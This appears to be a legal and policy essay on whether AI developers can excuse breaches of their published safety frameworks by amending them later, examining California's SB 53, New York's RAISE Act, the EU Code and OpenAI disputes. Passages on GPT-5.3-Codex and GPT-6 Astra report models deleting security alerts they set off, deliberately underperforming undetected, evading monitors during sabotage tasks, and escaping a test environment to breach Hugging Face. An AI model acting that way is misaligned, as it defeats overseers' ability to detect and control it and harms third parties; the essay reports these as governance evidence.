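# Can an AI developer cure a breach of its safety framework by amending the framework afterwards?

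## Safety frameworks, departures and amendments

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for catastrophic risks, what protections it will add if the tests turn up something dangerous, and who in the company decides whether a model goes ahead. These risks are on the scale of a biological weapon, a major cyberattack or an AI system escaping its developer's control. Anthropic publishes its framework as the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI as the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind as the Frontier Safety Framework. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve.

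For most of their history, no statute backed safety frameworks. California, New York and the European Union now attach legal duties to them, but all three also let developers revise their own frameworks. A developer could therefore breach its framework and amend it soon afterwards, which raises the question of whether the amendment can excuse the earlier breach.

### What a framework contains

Most frameworks centre on a conditional promise: if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability, the developer will not release it until certain safeguards are in place. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, the nonprofit that first proposed such documents, compares the twelve then published, with excerpts that show how the promise works in practice.

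The "if" part is a capability threshold. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology when it can give meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who is trying to make a known biological threat. It reaches the higher "Critical" threshold when it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Other developers apply the same idea by sorting their models into levels or tiers.

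The "then" part is a set of required safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could use to run the model without restrictions. Others limit what users can get out of the model after its release. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it deploys a model that has reached High. A model that reaches Critical needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

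Frameworks also set decision procedures, such as when tests take place, who reviews the results and who signs off. At Microsoft, executive officers or their delegates make the final decision on deployment. At Amazon, senior leadership reviews the evaluation of the safeguards before a go/no-go decision. Breaches of these procedures are probably the easiest to prove, because it is easier to check whether a test ran for ten days than to settle whether a model gives "meaningful" help to a novice.

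Not every framework has all of these parts. METR found that all twelve include deployment safeguards and some provision for updating the document, but only nine include capability thresholds and only eight include conditions for halting development. The frameworks also vary in precision. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks than before, but judges that they still have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear decision authority. Because a vague framework is hard to break, the problem of later amendments arises mostly for developers who wrote something definite. A developer who has just broken a definite rule also has a motive to replace it with a vague one.

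### From voluntary promise to legal duty

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. The framework defined levels of capability with matching safeguards, and the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own frameworks. Their agreement, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), calls these undertakings "voluntary commitments".

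Because the frameworks were voluntary, developers could also change them. OpenAI calls its framework a "living document". Magic, a small coding company, reserved the right to raise its danger threshold if public evidence emerged that more capable models were safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires board approval for any change, in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and publication of the new version on or before the day it takes effect. Such rules slow a developer down but give nobody outside the company a right to object. The July 2026 version, Anthropic's ninth, is still labelled a "voluntary framework", and the company addresses statutory requirements that go beyond it in separate documents.

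Developers had respectable reasons for leaving their frameworks open to amendment. Tests go out of date, and a rule that looked sensible can work badly in practice. In 2024, for example, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments after finding that the shorter one pushed its teams to test often instead of testing well. But as long as the promises were voluntary, it made little legal difference whether a developer revised a promise or broke it, and the likely consequence of either was criticism.

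Legislators then adopted safety frameworks, which the companies had invented, into law. California's legislature found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a survey of state bills up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the more ambitious proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

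The two state statutes require a large developer to have a framework and follow it. They list the topics it must cover but leave most of the content to the developer. Neither sets a minimum number of days for outside testing, for example, so a developer that tests for six days has not broken any statutory rule about length. But if its own framework promised ten days, it may have breached its duty to follow the framework. The developer therefore writes much of the standard it must meet, and it can also amend that standard later.

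### The three regimes

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Its framework duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had, together with their affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. That term covers foreseeable and material risks of death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or of more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A developer that fails to comply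 with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits late in the process, and the news outlet Transformer concluded in *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, written before the bill passed, that detecting violations would depend almost entirely on someone inside the company speaking up. A developer may revise its framework, which it must review every year, but it must publish its reasons for any material change.

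New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, applies from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version borrows California's thresholds for computing power and revenue and much of its wording, including a developer's duty to comply with its own framework and the provisions on review and revision. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The state's Attorney General enforces it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* predates the final text and gives maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million, which were dropped in negotiations. The Act's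 text, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, rules out private lawsuits under it. A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives incident reports and can issue regulations.

In the European Union, the AI Act is binding law, but the requirement for a safety framework comes from a voluntary code. The Act puts special duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. They can show compliance by signing the Safety and Security chapter of a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI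 Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Providers that don't sign must prove compliance by other adequate means. For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code, according to its *General FAQ* (2025). The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers started a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

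The European chapter sets more substantive requirements than the American statutes. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, a signatory must define measurable risk tiers, justify them, and proceed with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it very important that providers fix these tiers in advance, because this keeps them from adjusting their risk tolerance just before a release. Yet the chapter also requires signatories to keep their frameworks up to date, so a provider is expected both to commit itself in advance and to keep revising its framework. Outsiders may find it hard to follow the changes, because the provider gives the full framework to the Commission's AI Office but has to publish only a summary, and only in limited circumstances.

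### What a developer can do after a departure

A departure is conduct that does not match what the framework required at the time. It need not be deliberate or make anyone less safe. For example, a team may miscount days or misread which tier a model belongs to. Once the developer notices, it can respond in four ways, which are easy to confuse because three of them end with a new document on the company's website.

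A developer that has departed from its safety framework can admit the departure and restore compliance without amending the framework. It can finish the missing tests, restrict or withdraw the model in the meantime if necessary, and record what went wrong. Some frameworks already provide for this. OpenAI's framework commits the company to investigating potential noncompliance and taking "appropriate and proportional corrective action" where it substantiates a report. Anthropic makes a similar commitment, promises its board quarterly updates, and keeps the option of telling the public when a substantiated case involves a material safety risk.

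A developer can clarify its framework by stating what the existing words mean and presenting this as no change to what they require. Suppose a framework calls for ten days of testing but doesn't say whether two outside firms working side by side for five days each would satisfy it. A note that answers the question may be a fair reading of the old rule. If it is, there may have been no departure in the first place, so a developer accused of a breach has an incentive to call a change a clarification.

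The developer can amend the framework, which changes what the text requires for future releases. It accepts that the old rule said ten days, decides that ten was the wrong number, and adopts a different rule. In doing so, it makes no claim about the release that has already happened. It can also admit the departure at the same time, and a developer acting in good faith might well do both.

A developer can instead amend its framework after a release that departed from it, and claim that the amendment covers that release. The claim may be explicit, as when the new text states that it applies from a date before the release. It may also be implicit, as when the developer answers every question about the release by pointing to the current version of the framework. Either way, the developer is asserting that the amendment is a cure, meaning that it removes legal liability for a departure that has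 already happened.

Readers can't always tell from the new document's wording which of these a developer intends. One company could adopt the sentence "testing shall be of suitable length" as a prospective amendment, while another could adopt it to try to cure an earlier breach.

### A fictional case

The arguments can be tested on one invented example. A developer's published framework sorts models into tiers by how much they could help with cyberattacks. It requires outside experts to test any second-tier model for ten working days before release.

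The developer releases a new model in that tier on Monday 1 March 2027, after six working days of outside testing. It notices the shortfall on 8 March. On 15 March it adopts a new version of the framework, which replaces the ten-day rule with a requirement for outside testing "of suitable length".

In this example, the developer is large enough to fall under both state laws, offers the model in California, New York and the European Union, and has signed the European safety chapter. The old text of its framework has no exception that would allow a shorter test. By March 2027, both state statutes are in force and the Commission has its enforcement powers.

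The framework in place on 1 March required ten days of testing, and the developer tested for six. There is little doubt that a developer may change its testing rule for later models, since all three regimes provide for revision, though it is questionable whether "of suitable length" is an adequate rule. The harder question is whether the amendment of 15 March changes the legal position of the release of 1 March. Six days of testing might count as suitable under the amended framework, but it was four days short under the earlier one. No court appears to have ruled on a case of this kind.

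## Finding the text that bound the developer on the day

To decide whether the amendment of 15 March excuses the release of 1 March, a reviewer first has to establish what the developer had promised on 1 March. This is easy in the fictional case, because the developer has a single framework with a clear rule about testing. Real developers have published several safety documents, replaced them at different times and sometimes left themselves room for weaker safeguards. The reviewer then has to identify which document the law applies to, find its wording on the day of the release, and check whether that wording already allowed what the developer did.

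### Two documents, one of them binding

SB 53 requires a developer to comply only with its "frontier AI framework", the document the statute makes it publish, and not with every safety policy on its website. Less than two weeks before the law took effect, Anthropic announced that a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, would serve as its framework under SB 53, and that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The new document covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and it sorts models into tiers.

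OpenAI made a similar split on 28 May 2026. The introduction to its *Frontier Governance Framework* designates that document as the company's framework under SB 53, while the older Preparedness Framework continues alongside it. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and said the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal obligations.

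If a developer departs from its legal framework and then amends only its voluntary policy, the amendment can't cure the breach, because the text that the state enforces hasn't changed. The reverse case is more troubling. A company that breaks a promise found only in its voluntary policy has not breached its duty to follow its framework, and it can rewrite the promise without publishing the justification that SB 53 requires for a material modification. Anthropic could therefore drop its pledge to pause from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, without changing its SB 53 framework. The voluntary policy still has some legal relevance, because SB 53 separately forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that advertises a safeguard it has abandoned could violate that rule.

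The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety commitments, regards the arrangement as an escape route. Anthropic's voluntary policy is detailed but has no legal force. Gallagher's article for the group, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that the company's legally binding compliance document is vague and much thinner, and that it defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them.

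Anthropic's explanation is that the voluntary policy describes what best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. This has some merit, because if every ambition in a safety policy carried a penalty of up to a million dollars, companies would start removing them. That justifies having a second document, but it doesn't explain why the binding one should be thin, since nothing in SB 53 stops a company from writing concrete safeguards into both. Anthropic also wrote in its announcement that the law ensures such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". For Anthropic itself, that assurance covers only the commitments in its Frontier Compliance Framework.

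Cross-references can make it unclear whether one document is part of the other. OpenAI writes in its Governance Framework that the two texts "together describe OpenAI's practices", and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it decides on deployment. If those passages make the Preparedness Framework part of the legal framework, then amending the Preparedness Framework also amends the legal framework. It seems more natural to read them as keeping the two separate, because pointing readers to further detail is different from undertaking to follow it. Still, a regulator could argue otherwise, particularly about the decision procedures in that appendix.

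A document's status can also vary by jurisdiction. OpenAI's Governance Framework is its whole framework in California, but in the European Union it is only the public summary of a fuller framework that the AI Office receives. An outsider who finds that a release complied with the public document has therefore learned little about whether it complied with the fuller one.

### OpenAI's framework before May 2026

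SB 53's duties began on 1 January 2026, nearly five months before OpenAI published its Governance Framework. OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly during those months which document served as its framework under the law.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the obvious candidate for the binding text. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, treated it that way when reporting the Midas Project's allegation in February that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards the framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the wording and said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. As reported, OpenAI did not argue that the group was reading the wrong document.

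That silence does not amount to designating the Preparedness Framework as OpenAI's SB 53 framework. But OpenAI would be in a worse position if it was not, because the company had then apparently published no such framework for almost five months, and SB 53 requires it to publish one.

If the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legal framework until May, OpenAI amended its legal framework on 28 May by replacing that document with a different one. Promises that appeared only in the Preparedness Framework then stopped being enforceable for new models, even if their wording had not changed. A reviewer who only compared successive versions of each document would miss this, so the reviewer also needs a record of which document the company had designated on each date. The baseline for GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February, is most likely the Preparedness Framework. The baseline for anything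 released since 28 May is the Governance Framework.

### Proving what an earlier version required

The simplest evidence of a version is a number and a date on the document. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is marked as version 2, last updated on 15 April 2025. The Governance Framework has no version number, so if OpenAI replaced the file at the same web address, later readers might not realise there had been an earlier one.

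A changelog helps with this, and OpenAI promises to record material updates to the Governance Framework in one within 30 days, with its reasons. However, the developer decides which updates are material and how to describe them. After the April 2025 update to the Preparedness Framework, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular purpose). He wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Fortune, 2025), although he was glad overall that the company had updated the document. Readers can check a complaint like Adler's by comparing the full texts of the two versions, whether or not the company's own list of changes mentions the point.

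Outside monitors make such comparisons automatically. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, stores dated copies and gives each one a hash, a string of characters computed from the file's contents. Even a tiny change produces a different hash, so anyone with an old copy can show that it matches the one the service captured. But a hash can't show that the service captured the right document, or that the difference between two copies matters.

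The service's records for OpenAI's Governance Framework show both problems. The copies from 21 July and 11 August 2026 have different hashes, and ConductAtlas described the framework as "updated", but the only difference was in a list of recommended articles at the bottom of the page. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) for 2 September also concerns featured articles. The service recorded another change on 5 September and withdrew it a month later. ConductAtlas' *Change record · Artifact of a Superseded Extractor* (2026) explains that newer software found the same text in both captures, and that the supposed change came from the way the old software had read the page.

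OpenAI is not known to have amended the framework, but a reviewer who counted these entries without opening them would conclude that it had done so three times. The records are also weak evidence that the framework stayed the same. ConductAtlas seems to have been capturing the web page on which OpenAI announced the framework, which is a separate PDF linked from that page. OpenAI could have rewritten the PDF without triggering an entry.

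Public web archives, such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, are useful because neither the developer nor its critics control them. However, they show only what was online at the moment of capture, and they may save a page without the file it links to. In the fictional case, suppose an archive holds copies of the framework from 24 February and 16 March 2027. The first contains the ten-day rule and the second contains "of suitable length". The copies prove that the text changed, but not whether it changed before or after the release on 1 March. The developer's internal approval records would show when it adopted the new rule. If it published the rule on a different day, which of the two dates counts is a legal question.

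Some of the old text may never have been public. SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer that does so must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. If the ten-day rule had been redacted, no outsider could have shown that six days was too short, but the Attorney General could have sought the original during an investigation. The retention rule covers only redacted information and doesn't require a developer to leave superseded versions online, so it would help journalists, researchers and employees who may later want to hold a developer to its framework to save a copy on the day of a release.

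### Exception clauses

After finding the right text, the reviewer still has to read all of it, because a strict rule on one page may have an exception on another. For example, the April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires in a risk area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable protections. The reasoning is that once a dangerous model is available elsewhere with weak protections, strict safeguards on OpenAI's own model reduce the overall danger less.

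OpenAI attaches conditions to this permission:

- It must rigorously confirm that the other developer's model has changed the situation in this way.
- It must assess that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information that supports this claim.

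If OpenAI met all of these conditions and then released a model with weaker safeguards than usual, it would not have departed from its framework, because the framework in force at the time included the exception. OpenAI would therefore have no breach to cure. Outsiders could also have read the clause and objected to it before anyone relied on it, which they could not do if a developer added the same clause a week after the release.

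The conditions therefore matter as much as the permission. A developer might lower its safeguards in silence and acknowledge the adjustment only when a critic notices. On the natural reading of OpenAI's clause, that would be too late, because the acknowledgement has to accompany the adjustment. If a late announcement were enough, a developer could cure a departure without even amending its framework. The clause also covers only safeguards, so the fictional developer could not have used one like it to explain why it tested for six days when its framework required ten.

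OpenAI itself judges whether most of these conditions are met, which makes the clause hard to police. More broadly, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached their red lines, and that some of them cited conditions tied to competitors. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". That is a fair objection to what the companies have promised, but it doesn't affect whether a particular release broke the promise, because a reviewer has to apply even a generous exception as written.

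OpenAI's Governance Framework, the legal document, has no exception for releases by competitors. If OpenAI relied today on the clause in the Preparedness Framework, it would still have to show that the Governance Framework allowed the weaker safeguards. This might not be hard, because the Governance Framework asks for "appropriate" mitigations that keep risk at an acceptable level and seldom specifies which ones. Such loose wording can give a developer as much freedom as an exception, with no conditions attached. The clause may not survive anyway. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026.

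### The missing risk tiers

A dispute from September 2026 shows how much can depend on which document is chosen. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI's Governance Framework describes risk tiers numbered one to three. According to the report, OpenAI had not assigned a tier in any category to the major models it had released since publishing the framework: the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The models' system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release, did not mention the tiers and had no sections for the framework's four risk categories.

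OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. But the Midas Project pointed out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, one of the four categories in the Governance Framework. The gap stood out because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a contained testing environment. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said companies are free to choose their rules, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it".

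OpenAI responded that it was "confident" in its compliance with SB 53. It said it invests heavily in evaluating risks and shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It added that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and that the Governance Framework explains how its practices align with particular legal requirements. These statements do not directly address the missing tiers.

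All three releases came after 28 May, so the baseline is the Governance Framework. Its requirements are less clear than the accusation suggests. OpenAI writes there that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also promises to document its assessment results in a model report, which it equates with the transparency report under SB 53, and to publish details in system cards or other reporting. It does not expressly promise to publish a tier number for every model. The Midas Project has a better argument if it reads the framework together with the statute, which requires the transparency report to summarise the assessments carried out under the framework and their results. On that reading, a report that omits the tier is incomplete if the tier is the result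 of an assessment.

The allegation is weakest for the harmful manipulation category. The framework sets out no tiers for that risk, so there was none to assign, and it describes OpenAI's approach as exploratory.

For cyberattacks, OpenAI can argue that it published the substance under another name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that a Critical rating means the model, given suitable tools and access, can discover unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them with no human directing it. That is very close to the Governance Framework's description of Tier 3. Likewise, for biological weapons, Tier 2 closely resembles the Preparedness Framework's High threshold.

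No such translation is available for loss of control, where the allegation is strongest. A Tier 2 model can, among other things, reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI reports in the system card that when it pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and could sometimes get past internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is reliable evasion, and OpenAI would have put its answer on record by assigning a tier. The company can point out that the framework calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory and warns that they may change substantially. But that warning doesn't obviously suspend the tiers in the meantime.

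It is also possible that OpenAI assigned the tiers internally but did not publish them. In that case, it kept its promise to assess the models, and the only dispute is whether it reported the results properly. Only OpenAI or an investigator with access to its records could establish whether it assigned the tiers.

There is no sign that OpenAI reacted to the allegation by deleting the tiers from its framework, which would have been a direct example of an attempted cure. No amended version of the Governance Framework has come to light. The six entries in the Astra system card's change log between 9 and 29 September add no tiers; they revise the sections on alignment testing, correct some health benchmark results and add appendices on other products.

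OpenAI could still add the tiers to the system card. This would give readers the missing judgement, but the report that accompanied the release on 3 September would still have lacked it. Deleting the tiers from the framework would change the rule for future models, but earlier releases would still be measured against the May text unless an amendment can apply retroactively. OpenAI could also publish a clarification stating that the framework never required it to publish tiers. Its defence would then depend on whether the May wording can be read that way.

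## Deciding whether the text was clarified or changed

A developer that clarifies its framework instead of amending it claims that there was never a breach to cure. It may also avoid SB 53's requirement to justify a material modification within 30 days, since it can argue that it only explained the text and modified nothing. The dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell a clarification from a change.

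### The disputed requirement

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the company's first model to reach High for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*). A High rating requires OpenAI to secure the model's weights and stop customers from misusing the model. OpenAI had prepared for misuse with refusal training, automated monitoring of conversations and identity checks for some users.

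The dispute concerns another requirement, for protections against the model itself. For a model rated High for cybersecurity, OpenAI's table of safeguards in the framework requires protections "against misalignment" to meet its High standard "for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues goals its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving its overseers or sabotaging research.

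The neighbouring column of the table describes the risks that come with a High rating. Its first paragraph is about a growing volume of cyberattacks. The second begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" and warns that models able to get past OpenAI's monitoring or its isolated test environments could undermine the company's control of every other risk. Long-range autonomy is OpenAI's term for the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction.

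The Midas Project read the requirement literally. GPT-5.3-Codex was rated High, so OpenAI had to have safeguards against misalignment, and the group saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before deployment. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it needs these safeguards only when a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". He thought OpenAI was claiming ambiguity to avoid admitting that it hadn't followed its plan or updated it in time.

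### A note published on release day

OpenAI gave its reading in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which it published with the model. In a note at the end of the passage on internal deployment, the company said it had "recently realized" that the wording could give the impression that every High-rated model needs the safeguards. It did not change the framework itself, but promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions.

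The timing counts partly in OpenAI's favour. Nolan reported the Midas Project's allegation five days after the note appeared, so OpenAI does not seem to have invented its reading in response to a public accusation. OpenAI also drew attention to a problem that outsiders might have missed.

But OpenAI published the note too late for anyone outside the company to object before the release. By then it had its test results and knew which reading it needed. The requirement also applies to large-scale internal deployment, which can begin well before a public release. The system card describes GPT-5.3-Codex as internally deployed and outlines a monitoring system that covers all internal use of Codex through OpenAI's standard tools. If that use was large-scale and OpenAI already had reason to rate the model High, the safeguards were due before 5 February, and the note came after the conduct it was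 supposed to explain.

The same note would have been far more persuasive if OpenAI had published it in November 2025. OpenAI wrote that month, in the system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that it expected its models to cross the High cybersecurity threshold soon. For about three months, then, it knew the requirement would soon matter and could have explained it without a particular release at stake.

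### Whether a reader could have found this meaning beforehand

A real clarification should describe a meaning that a careful reader could have found in the old text. OpenAI has good evidence that its reading passes this test. On the day the framework came out in April 2025, the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman published a commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He wrote that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger safeguards against misalignment, and added in a footnote that they might apply only to models that also had long-range autonomy. Stein-Perlman is a harsh critic of OpenAI and was writing ten months before the company needed this reading, so he had no motive to invent it.

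Other parts of the framework also support OpenAI. The company selects safeguards by identifying the ways a risk could arise and choosing protections against each. If a cyber-capable model poses a misalignment risk only when it is also autonomous, then a model without autonomy has no such risk to protect against. A separate table on long-range autonomy lists as a "potential response" that OpenAI will require a report on misalignment safeguards for an autonomous model rated High in any category.

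So the ambiguity was real, regardless of Calvin's view. But the commentary also weakens OpenAI's position, because it publicly pointed out the problem long before the company "recently realized" it.

The fictional developer would fail this test outright. Nobody reading "ten working days" could conclude that it meant "of suitable length".

### Whether any sentence loses its effect

Lawyers often test an interpretation by asking whether it makes part of the document pointless. OpenAI's reading does badly on this test. Appendix C.2 of the framework lists the arguments OpenAI can use to show that it has dealt with the risk of a misaligned model. One of them is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously, and the suggested evidence is long-range autonomy evaluations. But on OpenAI's reading, only models with long-range autonomy need misalignment safeguards, so OpenAI could never use this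 argument for a model that needs them.

The appendix makes sense on the Midas Project's reading, under which every model rated High for cybersecurity needs a case that misalignment is under control. OpenAI can make that case by showing that the model isn't autonomous enough to do serious harm. OpenAI could answer that the appendix is illustrative and covers several kinds of capability, so one redundant entry proves little. But cybersecurity is the only category in which a High rating by itself triggers the misalignment requirement. The requirement also has an explicit condition, "for large-scale internal deployment", and OpenAI could easily have added another for autonomy.

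The Midas Project's reading is therefore better, though not the only one possible. Under it, OpenAI must show that a High-rated model lacks autonomy before it can do without other safeguards, whereas under OpenAI's reading those safeguards aren't required until someone finds that the model has autonomy.

That difference mattered in February because OpenAI, as it acknowledged in the system card, had no robust evaluations or threshold for long-range autonomy. It had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests how well models complete command-line tasks. It had handled uncertainty about cybersecurity in the opposite way, applying the High rating without definitive evidence because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

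The evidence on the model's autonomy was mixed:

- In simulated attacks on computer networks, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios, against 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- During one such exercise, the model found a key in a log, used it to enter the system that recorded security alerts, and deleted the alerts it had set off.
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours.
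- Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage cyber operations.

The Midas Project added that a less advanced OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This evidence makes it hard to see how OpenAI could have confidently ruled out long-range autonomy, although it doesn't prove that the more advanced model met OpenAI's demanding definition. Apollo Research, which tested that model for deception and sabotage, warned that the model's growing capabilities may reduce confidence in safety arguments based mainly on what a model can't do.

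Even on the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI might have had a defence. It could have presented its proxy tests and the Safety Advisory Group's judgement as the argument for lack of autonomy that Appendix C.2 allows, and the dispute would then have been about the quality of that evidence. It could not have relied on its monitoring of internal use, because that system reviewed the model's actions only afterwards, and OpenAI acknowledged in the card that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

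### Whether the developer acted on it earlier

If a company has applied a rule in the same way for years, its account of what the rule means deserves some trust. OpenAI had no such record, because the requirement first applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. Its earlier models rated High for biology didn't establish a record either, because that rating requires protection against misuse and theft but not against misalignment.

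The company's internal records could supply the missing evidence. A draft from April 2025 that made autonomy a condition would strongly support OpenAI. If its staff spent the winter preparing misalignment safeguards for the first High-rated model and dropped them as the release approached, the note would look much more like an amendment. The minutes of the Safety Advisory Group would also be useful, because the framework requires the group to review proposed changes, and a company that calls its note a clarification can skip that review.

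A reviewer should give little weight to whether the developer calls a change a clarification. In the changelog for the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI used "clarify" when it abandoned a method of checking safeguards that it now considered flawed. It used the same word for the section on marginal risk, which lets it lower safeguards in response to a competitor's release. Stein-Perlman described that section as new.

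### What happened to OpenAI's reading

OpenAI is not known to have put its reading into the text of any framework. The Governance Framework contains neither the disputed requirement nor the autonomy condition. OpenAI was still using the Preparedness Framework on 1 September, when it explained Astra's Critical rating in *Path to Astra*. Four weeks later, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was "working on a framework" for its newer training practices. No revised Preparedness Framework is known to have appeared since.

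The models that escaped OpenAI's test environment in July then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project argued that the requirement now applied even on OpenAI's own reading, since the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy" (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). His argument is strong as a point about OpenAI's promises, but its legal force is doubtful, because the requirement has appeared only in the voluntary document since May, and nobody had settled what it meant before then.

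California's Attorney General has taken no known public action over GPT-5.3-Codex. In February his office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. On 16 November he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". A court could therefore examine how OpenAI applies its safety documents, but the case centres on a different event.

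### Who bears the cost of ambiguity

When a rule has two plausible meanings and no earlier practice settles which applies, choosing either one will disadvantage someone. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. That seems right, because OpenAI wrote the rule, could rewrite it at any time, and knew better than anyone when a model was about to trigger it. Outsiders could only point out the problem, as Stein-Perlman did. If developers could choose the more convenient meaning after testing a model, they would also benefit from writing ambiguous rules.

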